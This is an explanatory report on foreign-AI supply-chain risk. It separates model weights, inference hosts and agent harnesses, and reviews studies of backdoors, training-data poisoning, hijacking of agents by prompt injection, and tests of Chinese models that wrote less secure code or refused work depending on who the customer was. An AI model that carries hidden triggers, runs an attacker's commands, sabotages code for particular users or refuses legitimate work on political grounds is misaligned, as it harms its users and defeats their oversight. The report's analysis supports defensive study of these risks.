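# Who Trained the Model, Who Runs It and Who Controls the Agent: Three Separate AI Supply Chain Risks

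## What are the three layers behind a "foreign AI model"?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its output for a given input depends on its weights, a set of numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) fixed during training. The organisation that trained the weights is the developer, and running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights of what are called open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, points out that few developers of open-weight models also publish the training data and code. A buyer therefore usually gets the weights without a record of what went into them.

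Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and Americans now argue about whether it is safe to use a "foreign" model. "Foreign" can describe the developer that trained the weights, the host whose computers run inference, or the company that wrote the harness. The harness, also called agent scaffolding, is the software around the model that gathers its input, offers it tools and acts on its output. In a single product, these can be three organisations in three countries, each with access to different things. Most of the published evidence comes from American tests of Chinese models, as do the examples below, but the analysis applies to any pair of countries. For a Brazilian ministry using an American model on American servers, both the developer and the host are foreign.

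The use of Chinese models is hard to measure because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, and nobody can see all of those machines. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 models from Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish weights. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, as the report acknowledges, because automated systems repeatedly download the same small model, while a company may download a model once and run a large service on it.

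In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for models that researchers had used, not just mentioned. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and Chinese families made up 60.5% of that use. Much of the use of Chinese models comes from China itself. Dunivin's adjusted estimate is that 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institution used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China.

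American companies use these models but spend little on them. A House report of November 2026 named Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the code editor Cursor as users, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (2026). The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed nearly 400 people in charge of AI at American companies. It found that 89% of those companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones, but that open models made up only 4% of spending on models overall, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The 4% figure probably understates actual use because open models are cheap.

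### One request through a coding agent

A coding agent combines a language model with a harness to write software. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains step by step how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles a request. For example, a programmer might ask Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

The harness, Codex, acts first. It runs on the programmer's computer and assembles a package of text: standing instructions for the model, a list of tools and their descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current folder, any instructions the programmer has saved, and the request itself. One of the tools runs commands on the computer and another searches the web. The harness's developer decided what goes into this package. If that developer is a foreign company, its code is already running on the machine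 that holds the project's files before any model produces output.

The package then goes to the host. Codex normally sends it to OpenAI's interface, but the programmer can change the address to any server that accepts the same format. The host has to read the package to run the model on it, and it arranges the contents into the final prompt. On OpenAI's servers, the host also supplies the system message, the part of the prompt with the highest priority. A foreign host would therefore see everything the harness sent and could add to it.

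The weights are first used at this step. The host's computers break the prompt into tokens, which are numbers that stand for short pieces of text, and use the weights to work out which tokens follow. The result is either a final answer or a tool call, which is text in a set format that names a tool and what to do with it. In Bolin's example, the tool call is a command to print the contents of the README. A foreign developer has influence at this step through the weights it trained earlier, though it may have no connection to any of the computers involved. The weights only produce text and cannot open a file or contact a server.

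The harness runs the tool call on the programmer's computer, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the host. This repeats until the model's output contains no more tool calls, and Bolin notes that a single turn may involve hundreds of them. The host starts with only a request and some settings, but it can end up with the contents of every file the agent has read. The harness also limits what tool calls may do, so if the harness is foreign, a foreign company decides what those limits are and whether to include them at all. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, but tools the programmer has added from other suppliers run outside the sandbox and need their own limits.

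### The eight combinations

Each layer can be domestic or foreign, which gives eight combinations. In the table, the user is American and the foreign suppliers are Chinese.

| Weights | Host | Harness | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Domestic | Domestic | Codex with OpenAI's model on OpenAI's servers |
| Foreign | Domestic | Domestic | Chinese weights on an American cloud, in an American product |
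| Domestic | Foreign | Domestic | An American agent that uses American open weights on a Chinese cloud |
| Domestic | Domestic | Foreign | A Chinese code editor that calls an American model |
| Foreign | Foreign | Domestic | An American agent pointed at a Chinese company's servers |
| Foreign | Domestic | Foreign | A Chinese agent that uses Chinese weights on an American cloud |
| Domestic | Foreign | Foreign | A Chinese agent that uses American open weights on a Chinese cloud |
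| Foreign | Foreign | Foreign | A Chinese company's own chat app |

Many people picture the chat app when they hear "Chinese AI". DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, trains the model, runs it and writes the app. In its February 2026 privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) tells users that it collects, processes and stores their personal data in China, may use what they type to train its models, and may pass data to public authorities where it believes in good faith that this is necessary. The policy does not cover products that other companies build on DeepSeek's platform, and DeepSeek refers users of those products to the companies that operate them.

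Running a Chinese model on an American cloud is a different arrangement, even when DeepSeek trained the model. *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, would run models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba for its customers. AWS promises to keep customers' data in their region and not to share it with the model's developer. Customers have to trust Amazon, rather than the developer, to keep that promise.

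When an American agent is connected to a Chinese company's servers, the user sees an American program, but the files go to China. A programmer could set this up in Codex by changing one line of settings, provided the Chinese server accepts Codex's format. The reverse case, a Chinese editor that calls an American model, is hypothetical here, but a company could plausibly buy one. Its advertising could truthfully name a well-known American model. A buyer who asked only about the model would be reassured, even though the editor would be reading the company's source code and running commands on its machines.

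Real products often don't fit neatly into one of the eight boxes. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the base for its own flagship model, so the weights have both a Chinese and a Singaporean history. Training provenance therefore includes who trained the weights, on what data, and who modified them afterwards. Hosting can also involve more than one country. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa. Hosting jurisdiction here means every state whose law can compel the host, whether through the server's location, the host's nationality or its ownership. Some users reach models through a gateway, a service that passes each request to one of several hosts, and may not know which host received it. Open weights also let the user's own organisation run the model, which is called self-hosting.

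Park and Shih (2026), in *Margin of Safety #60*, a blog post for the investment firm Forgepoint Capital, also distinguish three layers but divide them differently. Their innermost layer is the core model, which can only receive and return text. The harness around it adds memory and tools, and this is where they see the first openings for malicious code. The outermost layer is the application, the finished product, which includes the interface, business logic and payments, and often relies on a remote service. They use these layers to explain why some companies are willing to run DeepSeek's model themselves but forbid their employees to use the DeepSeek app.

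In this scheme, the host is a feature of many applications. That works for the DeepSeek app, where one company supplies everything, but less well for Codex connected to a model on a Chinese server. The core model is then Chinese and the harness and application are American, but those labels don't show that a Chinese company receives the programmer's files. In this report, the host is therefore a separate layer. The other parts of Park and Shih's application are grouped with the harness, because both are code that handles the user's data before and after the model does.

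### Four threats to the user

Loss of data means that the user's prompts, files or passwords reach someone who should not have them. If software sends them out, this is called exfiltration. A remote host receives the data in the ordinary course of inference, without any exfiltration, which people often overlook when they argue about Chinese AI. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, warns that users of Chinese open-weight models submit code and business plans, fragments of which are "deposited directly into systems accessible to China's security services." That fear is reasonable for someone who types into a Chinese company's app, but it does not follow for someone who runs the same company's weights on an American cloud, where the developer takes no part in the exchange.

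A trained-in behaviour is a tendency stored in the model's weights. Someone may have planted it, the law of the developer's country may require it, or it may be an accident of the training data. A planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present is a backdoor. Park and Shih give the example of a model that steers programmers towards software packages with flaws that the model's makers already know about. They add that using a Western developer's model does not rule this out. Western companies buy training data from crowdsourcing platforms that, according to press reports, vet their workers lightly, so a hostile state could sign up and contribute data. They acknowledge that nobody has shown this has happened, but they suspect that few people have looked.

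Misuse of tools covers actions that an agent takes with the user's permissions but against the user's interests, such as deleting files, installing a program or changing code. A malicious harness can do this directly, while the weights can do it only through a tool call that a harness carries out. An outsider can also cause it through agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads and follows. The threats can overlap, since a hijacked agent that emails out a password file has also caused a loss of data.

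The last threat is loss of access. A host can close an account, raise its prices, obey a government's order to cut off foreigners, or run out of computing capacity. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The company also planned to publish K3's weights within days, which would let other organisations host the model. Anyone who already has a copy of the weights keeps it if the developer's service closes.

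All four threats fall on the person or organisation that uses the model. What other people do with a freely available model is a separate problem, outside the question here, because a hospital that refuses to use K3 is no safer from a criminal who does use it. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says that anyone with the computing power can use open weights for cyber attacks. Governments study that danger in its own right, and the British and American AI testing institutes examined K3's hacking abilities together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

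Policy writing tends to put the two problems in one list. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, groups security flaws and political slant in Chinese models with chip smuggling, use by the Chinese military, and a DeepSeek model that complied with every request for help with hacking and scams in a US government test. The flaws and the slant can hurt a user. Smuggling and military use may justify government action, but they don't make the model more dangerous to the company that runs it. The DeepSeek model's compliance helps criminals harm other people, but it may also put users at risk, because a model that refuses so little may follow harmful instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

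## What can model weights do on their own?

During inference, software uses the weights to calculate how likely each token in the model's vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the response is complete. For a prompt x and a possible response y, the weights determine only p(y | x), the probability of y given x.

A program has to ask the operating system to open a connection, read a file or send an email, and the model's calculation contains no such request. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that a model on a machine cut off from the network has no means to "phone home", even if its weights encode malicious intent. But a model file can contain harmful code as well as weights, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack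 that hides instructions in the chat template, a small script that comes with the weights and arranges the prompt.

Using a model doesn't change its weights. When a chat app appears to remember last week's conversation, software has saved some notes and added them to the new prompt. A developer that publishes its weights therefore can't see what other people type into their copies, send those copies new instructions or repair them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because other people already had copies.

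The model's output does harm only when a person believes it, a program includes it or a harness executes it. For example, a one-line command that downloads and runs a script from the internet does nothing in a chat window unless someone copies and runs it. A program that drafts installation guides might pass the same command on to thousands of customers, and a coding agent might run it immediately. Natanzi and Tang (2026) similarly point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that text which is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to change a database.

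Model weights can put the user at risk in four ways: through a planted backdoor, poisoning by an outsider, a side effect of content rules, or weak resistance to hostile input.

### Planted backdoors

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. The researchers fine-tuned a small model (trained an existing model further on a small dataset) to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The finished model answers Lima when someone asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, but it answers Quito if the phrase comes before the question.

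To state this formally, let p be the clean model, b the backdoored model and m the behaviour that the attacker wants. T(x) equals 1 if the prompt x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Then:

b(y | x) = p(y | x) when T(x) = 0

b(y | x) = m(y | x) when T(x) = 1

Real backdoors only approximate this. Researchers check the first line by measuring clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts that the model still answers correctly. They check the second by measuring the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour. A good backdoor has a success rate near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

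T(x) is 0 for almost all the prompts sampled in ordinary testing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French in response to a nine-token Latin phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁵ possible nine-token strings, so nobody would find the phrase by trying strings at random.

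A trigger can be a phrase, but Matsuoka also lists a combination of topics, a date, a language, the name of a connected tool, and details that build up over several turns of a conversation. In his version of the formula, T depends on the agent's tools, memory and retrieved documents as well as the typed prompt. A model that behaves well in a chat window may therefore behave differently inside an agent. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger, so a buyer could activate the backdoor by adapting the model to its own needs.

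### Who could set off a trigger after release?

Nobody can send a command to the weights, so the trigger has to arrive in the input. An attacker with access to the finished product can type it in. If the product is a company's internal assistant, an outsider could put the trigger in an email, a support ticket or an uploaded document. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes such a case, in which a malicious provider releases a backdoored model and a company uses it to summarise incoming messages and draft replies. When a message contains the trigger, the model adds a line that sends readers to the attacker's website, and staff may forward it without noticing. The host and the harness also write parts of the prompt, so either could insert a trigger.

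Some backdoors can be triggered by the victim's own request, without the attacker doing anything at the time. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used file paths containing the word "anthropic" as triggers, which could easily appear on computers at that company. In the experiment, the model responded with a command to download and run a script from the attacker's address. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, which partly gets around the weights being fixed. The attack still requires a harness that runs the command and a network connection that allows the download. Without them, the attacker may never learn that the trigger fired.

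### Poisoned public data

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone can publish a web page, so an outsider can try to poison the training data without the developer's help. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

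Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (in effect, weights). Each model normally got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

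The researchers then asked the models to continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and measured how improbable the output was. A hundred poisoned documents did not reliably poison any model. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents much more than on their share of the data. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

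Gibberish is easy to teach a model but of little use to an attacker, except to make the model unusable. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the study's pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The threshold of 250 isn't universal either. *SilentCall* (2026), which fine-tuned a small model to make hidden tool calls, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 produced a working backdoor. The choice of examples matters too. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), different sets of the same size from the same pool had success rates from 3% to 80%.

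Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive post-training and make a model produce a dangerous command. They poisoned only the pretraining data. Many of the poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes and mentioned in passing that a certain file path calls for a command that downloads and runs code. The researchers then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands, and the backdoor survived. When the file path was present, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. It almost never did so without the file path. The models used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3, but the researchers trained their own weights, so the results are not evidence about Alibaba's models.

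That result required poisoning 0.1% of the data, roughly half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. Reliable control over an agent therefore seems to take far more than 250 documents, though an attacker who reaches many users may not need reliability.

American developers train on the public web as well. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text posted in a comment section would reach the training data. The researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and applied the filters behind Dolma 3, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of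 the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, and only about 6,500 of those pages would have a comment section. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, but a state or a criminal group could easily automate posting on that scale.

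The effect of model size is much less clear. Graf and colleagues used poison that favoured one company over a rival, and found that post-training removed more of the effect in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their attack worked better on larger models. The two groups planted different behaviours and measured them differently, and their models were far smaller than leading commercial ones.

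The 250-document result often comes up in arguments about Chinese models. In the War on the Rocks article *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) cites it, then warns that companies building on Chinese models inherit any "deliberately engineered backdoors" they contain. But the study is about outsiders who can slip only a little text into the training data. As *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a malicious developer can poison as much of its training data as it likes, even all of it. The small number of documents needed makes attacks by outsiders more plausible, whatever the developer's nationality, but it adds little to the case against Chinese developers, who could have planted a backdoor anyway.

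### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to protect a model from poisoning. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that it can make poisoning more effective. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered 72.0% of Michael's ordinary questions in German, but never answered other users in German. Training for longer on Michael's lists alone did not have this effect.

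Their explanation is that, in the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together. Training can link German to either, and it favours the task because the task is a much larger part of each example. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better predictor. They describe this with a simple statistical model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

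L is the fraction of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present. P and N are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the model's tendency to stay as it was, with a for its resistance to linking the trait to the task and c for its resistance to linking it to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it rises to 0.76. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. This matches the experiment, in which the German disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions.

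The effect also occurred with a harmful trait. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating on simple tasks, each with a prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (broadly, harmful or hostile), compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When clean answers under a normal prompt made up most of the training set, the rate under the grading prompt rose to 15.7%.

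These experiments only fine-tuned two small language models, and large amounts of poisoned data sometimes worked without any clean data. The number lists carry a trait only between models that start from the same weights. An American developer that trains its own model from scratch should not pick up a trait from a Chinese model's numbers, but a company that fine-tunes Qwen on Qwen's output might. The backdoor result matters most for developers that buy or borrow training data. A developer could test a dataset by itself, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing in clean data of the same kind.

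### Content rules and weak resistance

Model weights can cause harm even when nobody has planned an attack. Fedasiuk notes that Beijing requires Chinese models to censor output that it considers a threat to "social stability". This directly causes missing or slanted answers on political subjects, which harm users who believe them. It may also have side effects, because training on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour on other subjects. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the models began to answer general questions as if they were living in the 19th century. Adding clean examples with current names made most of this behaviour depend on a trigger and raised its rate in Qwen3-8B from 8.1% to 71.9%.

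Training a model to avoid certain political subjects could plausibly have a similar effect, such as making it write worse code whenever a prompt mentions one of them. In the formula for a backdoor, T(x) would be 1 for those prompts. Unlike with a backdoor, nobody would have chosen the behaviour m or kept the trigger secret. Users could trigger the behaviour by accident, and an attacker who noticed the pattern could exploit it. This could happen in any country where a law or company policy leads a developer to train a model to avoid particular subjects.

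A model may also do too little to resist hostile input. Natanzi and Tang distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which gets a model to break its safety rules. According to Fedasiuk, a US government test found that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking techniques, while comparable American models complied with 8%. This test measured jailbreaking, where the user wants the harmful answer. Finding out whether R1 is also easy to hijack through prompt injection would require a separate test.

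Agent hijacking gives an attacker much of what a backdoor would, without access to the training data. The attacker can write the hidden instructions long after the model's release and change them as needed. A model with no hidden behaviour can therefore still do serious damage. Matsuoka makes this point about a clean but "modestly susceptible" model in a harness with too many permissions.

### Is there "nothing intrinsic in the weights"?

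Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* quotes Jason Martin, a researcher at the AI security company HiddenLayer: "There's nothing intrinsic in the weights that says it's going to compromise you." He adds that a model installed on a company's own computers will not send data to China by itself. His claim about sending data is correct, for the reasons given above.

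The first sentence is true if it means that a Chinese origin does not create a special kind of technical flaw. All four threats can occur in a model from any country, but origin can affect how likely they are, since it determines which government can pressure the developer and which content rules the developer must follow. The sentence is wrong if it means that no weights can work against their user, because Hu and colleagues built weights that do.

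HiddenLayer also examined DeepSeek-R1 and, according to Gradient Flow, found no evidence of backdoors specific to its country of origin. This is somewhat reassuring, but a failed search can't prove that a model has no backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that shows it how to change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it. The researchers proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a bank that can only test the model's answers has no practical way to find even one input that reveals the backdoor. For some simple types of model, inspecting the weights and training data doesn't help either. The proofs cover models that sort inputs into categories, so they don't show that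 backdoors in language models are always undetectable.

Martin's statement is most defensible when a person checks the weights' output before anything acts on it. That rarely happens with a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands in a single turn.

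## What has been found in models trained in China?

Researchers mostly test Chinese models for trained-in behaviour in one of two ways. Some ask a model to write software and count the security flaws, to see whether the number depends on who the customer is. Others ask political questions and compare the answers with the Chinese government's positions. The political slant is easy to demonstrate, and several independent groups have found it. The evidence on insecure code is much more limited and comes mainly from two American companies, neither of which published enough figures for a reader to check the statistics.

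### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known result comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike tested the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1, the full 671-billion-parameter model, rather than DeepSeek's app or online service. DeepSeek's servers therefore could not filter the output or add to the prompt, so any odd behaviour came from the weights.

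The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 categories, such as database access and cryptography. For each task, they changed only the system message, which always began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Most of the 121 versions went on to describe a customer, a place or a political group, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and one added nothing. The researchers sent each combination of task and version five times, for a total of 121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model then scored every response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

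With nothing added to the prompt, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points, which is about one extra vulnerable program for every 12 requests. A policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD (2025) described DeepSeek's performance as having "declined dramatically", which is too strong for a change of that size. CrowdStrike says that mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't give the rates.

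CrowdStrike also describes individual failures. When asked for code to process PayPal payments for a bank in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the code and handled users' data insecurely. Its response still described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, the researchers requested a complete website for a Uyghur group. R1 built a working site with a sign-up page and an admin panel, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. When the researchers repeated the request, every result had severe flaws. CrowdStrike says a similar request for a football fan club produced milder flaws, but it gives no count.

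R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases it produced a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of code, before refusing in a single sentence. This difference in refusals is the study's firmest result, because refusals are easy to recognise, the gap between the models is very large, and no outside filter was present to cause it.

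### Could the automated judge explain the difference?

The 8.2-point rise in vulnerable code depends on the judge's accuracy. A CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen responses by hand and found that the judge had correctly classified the code as vulnerable or not in 91% of them. Its error rate of about 9% is slightly larger than the 8.2-point rise.

This doesn't mean that errors created the effect. Let v be the true share of vulnerable programs, s the share of vulnerable programs that the judge catches, and f the share of secure programs that it wrongly flags. The reported rate r is then:

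r = s·v + f·(1 − v)

If s and f are the same with and without the mention of Tibet, the difference between the two reported rates is:

r₁ − r₀ = (s − f)(v₁ − v₀)

Errors that are equally common under both prompts make an effect look smaller. With s = 0.91 and f = 0.09, the factor (s − f) is 0.82, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8.2.

The judge could create a false effect if it scored responses to some prompts more harshly than others. Code for a customer in Tibet may mention Tibet in its comments or file names, and the judge, which is also a language model, might react to the word. If its false alarm rate doubled from 9% to about 18% for that version of the prompt, that alone would account for the whole difference. The 85 hand-scored responses are too few to rule this out, since there is less than one for each of the 121 versions. They also leave the judge's overall accuracy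 uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 83% to 95%.

The gap could also be due to chance. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses (50 tasks, five times each). If the 19% and the 27.2% each come from 250 responses, luck alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. That would be fairly convincing for a single comparison, but CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the baseline. Three or four of them should show a gap that large, in one direction or the other, even if the wording made no difference. This is a rough calculation, since five answers to the same task are not fully independent.

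CrowdStrike probably has the data to settle this. Its list of phrases is consistent with each place or group appearing with 12 different customers. That would give 3,000 responses that mention Tibet, enough to measure an effect of a few percentage points quite precisely. The company reports that several phrases made a statistically significant difference, but not how many phrases it tested, what the combined rates were, or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. It also gives the Western models' rates of vulnerable code only for unmodified prompts, so readers can't tell whether mentioning Tibet affected those models too.

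### Booz Allen's test of five models

Booz Allen, a large American defence and technology contractor, tested newer models in May 2026. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company tested whether the models write worse code for the US government and whether they refuse work that Beijing would dislike. The table gives the two main results. The figures for flaws are changes in a vulnerability score relative to a neutral prompt.

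| Model | Change in flaws under a US government prompt | Refusals of China-related government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

The Chinese models differ widely. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models tested, which included Claude. A buyer who excluded Chinese models would have rejected the one that wrote the most secure code in the test.

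Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* gives more detail, which raises several doubts. The researchers ran 3,389 tests, combining eight coding tasks with 27 descriptions of the customer, two languages and five longer personas. They scored only 1,016 of these for flaws and attribute the missing scores to refusals. But the refusal rates in the table average 35%, even on tasks designed to provoke refusals, so refusals alone probably don't explain why 70% of the tests have no score. Spread evenly, 1,016 scores would leave fewer than eight for each combination of model and customer description. Booz Allen doesn't give the number of responses behind each percentage or a margin of error.

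Leaving out refusals can also distort the comparison. For example, suppose a model writes simple programs with one flaw each and complex programs with five. Under a neutral prompt, it writes ten of each, so the average is three flaws per program. If the government prompt leads it to refuse five of the simple tasks, the average for the remaining 15 programs rises by 22% to 3.7, although no program has become worse. If the model refused complex tasks instead, the average would fall.

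Some of the personas contain security instructions. The neutral persona is a senior software engineer told only to build the project. The American persona works for a defence contractor, has to meet named US government security standards, and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". The two personas therefore differ in both the customer's identity and the demand for security, so Claude's 18% improvement might simply show that it follows security instructions well.

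It is unclear whether this affects the main result. Booz Allen labels the chart of changes as a test of a "U.S.-federal-agency trigger", which suggests that it added only a short phrase with no security instructions, but the chart's title refers to a "persona". If Booz Allen used the longer text, Qwen's result is even stranger, because the model wrote worse code when instructed to write secure code. It may have made more mistakes because it tried to add more security features. Booz Allen also wrote a Chinese persona with similar security language, but it did not publish a comparison of the two personas, which would have been fairer.

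A single American model can't represent all American models. Claude Opus 4.6 is an expensive commercial model, while anyone can download Qwen3-Coder. Booz Allen would have needed to test several American models, including cheap and open-weight ones, to separate the effect of nationality from ordinary differences between models. It might then have found that some of them also write worse code for a federal agency.

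The results also can't be tied to the weights with confidence, because a host can add instructions to the prompt or filter the answers. Booz Allen's report lists both cloud services and local copies among the conditions it tested, but Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* cites a Booz Allen representative as saying that the team used the Chinese models online and did not run them locally. In one test, MiniMax's reasoning included a rule against military work, introduced with "According to my instructions", but the model wrote the code anyway, with calls to six software libraries that don't exist. Booz Allen attributes the rule to training, but a host could have put it in the prompt.

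The account of the refusals is inconsistent too. Booz Allen wrote 20 prompts about work for US agencies, some concerning China and others Russia. It states that every Chinese model refused the China-related prompts "in all cases", which cannot be true if DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8% of them. The comparison with Russia is still useful, because a model that helps a US agency investigate Russian theft of trade secrets but won't help with the same investigation into China does not refuse government work in general.

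Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. It still recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. As Help Net Security notes, the company sells AI evaluation services and does government technology work, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Would anyone write such a prompt?

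Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural. He argued that a real government employee is unlikely to tell a coding model that they work for the FBI, and that political or institutional keywords may change the output of any model. He also thought Booz Allen had published too little evidence to support its claims about causes or about Chinese models in general. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is a best practice in security testing.

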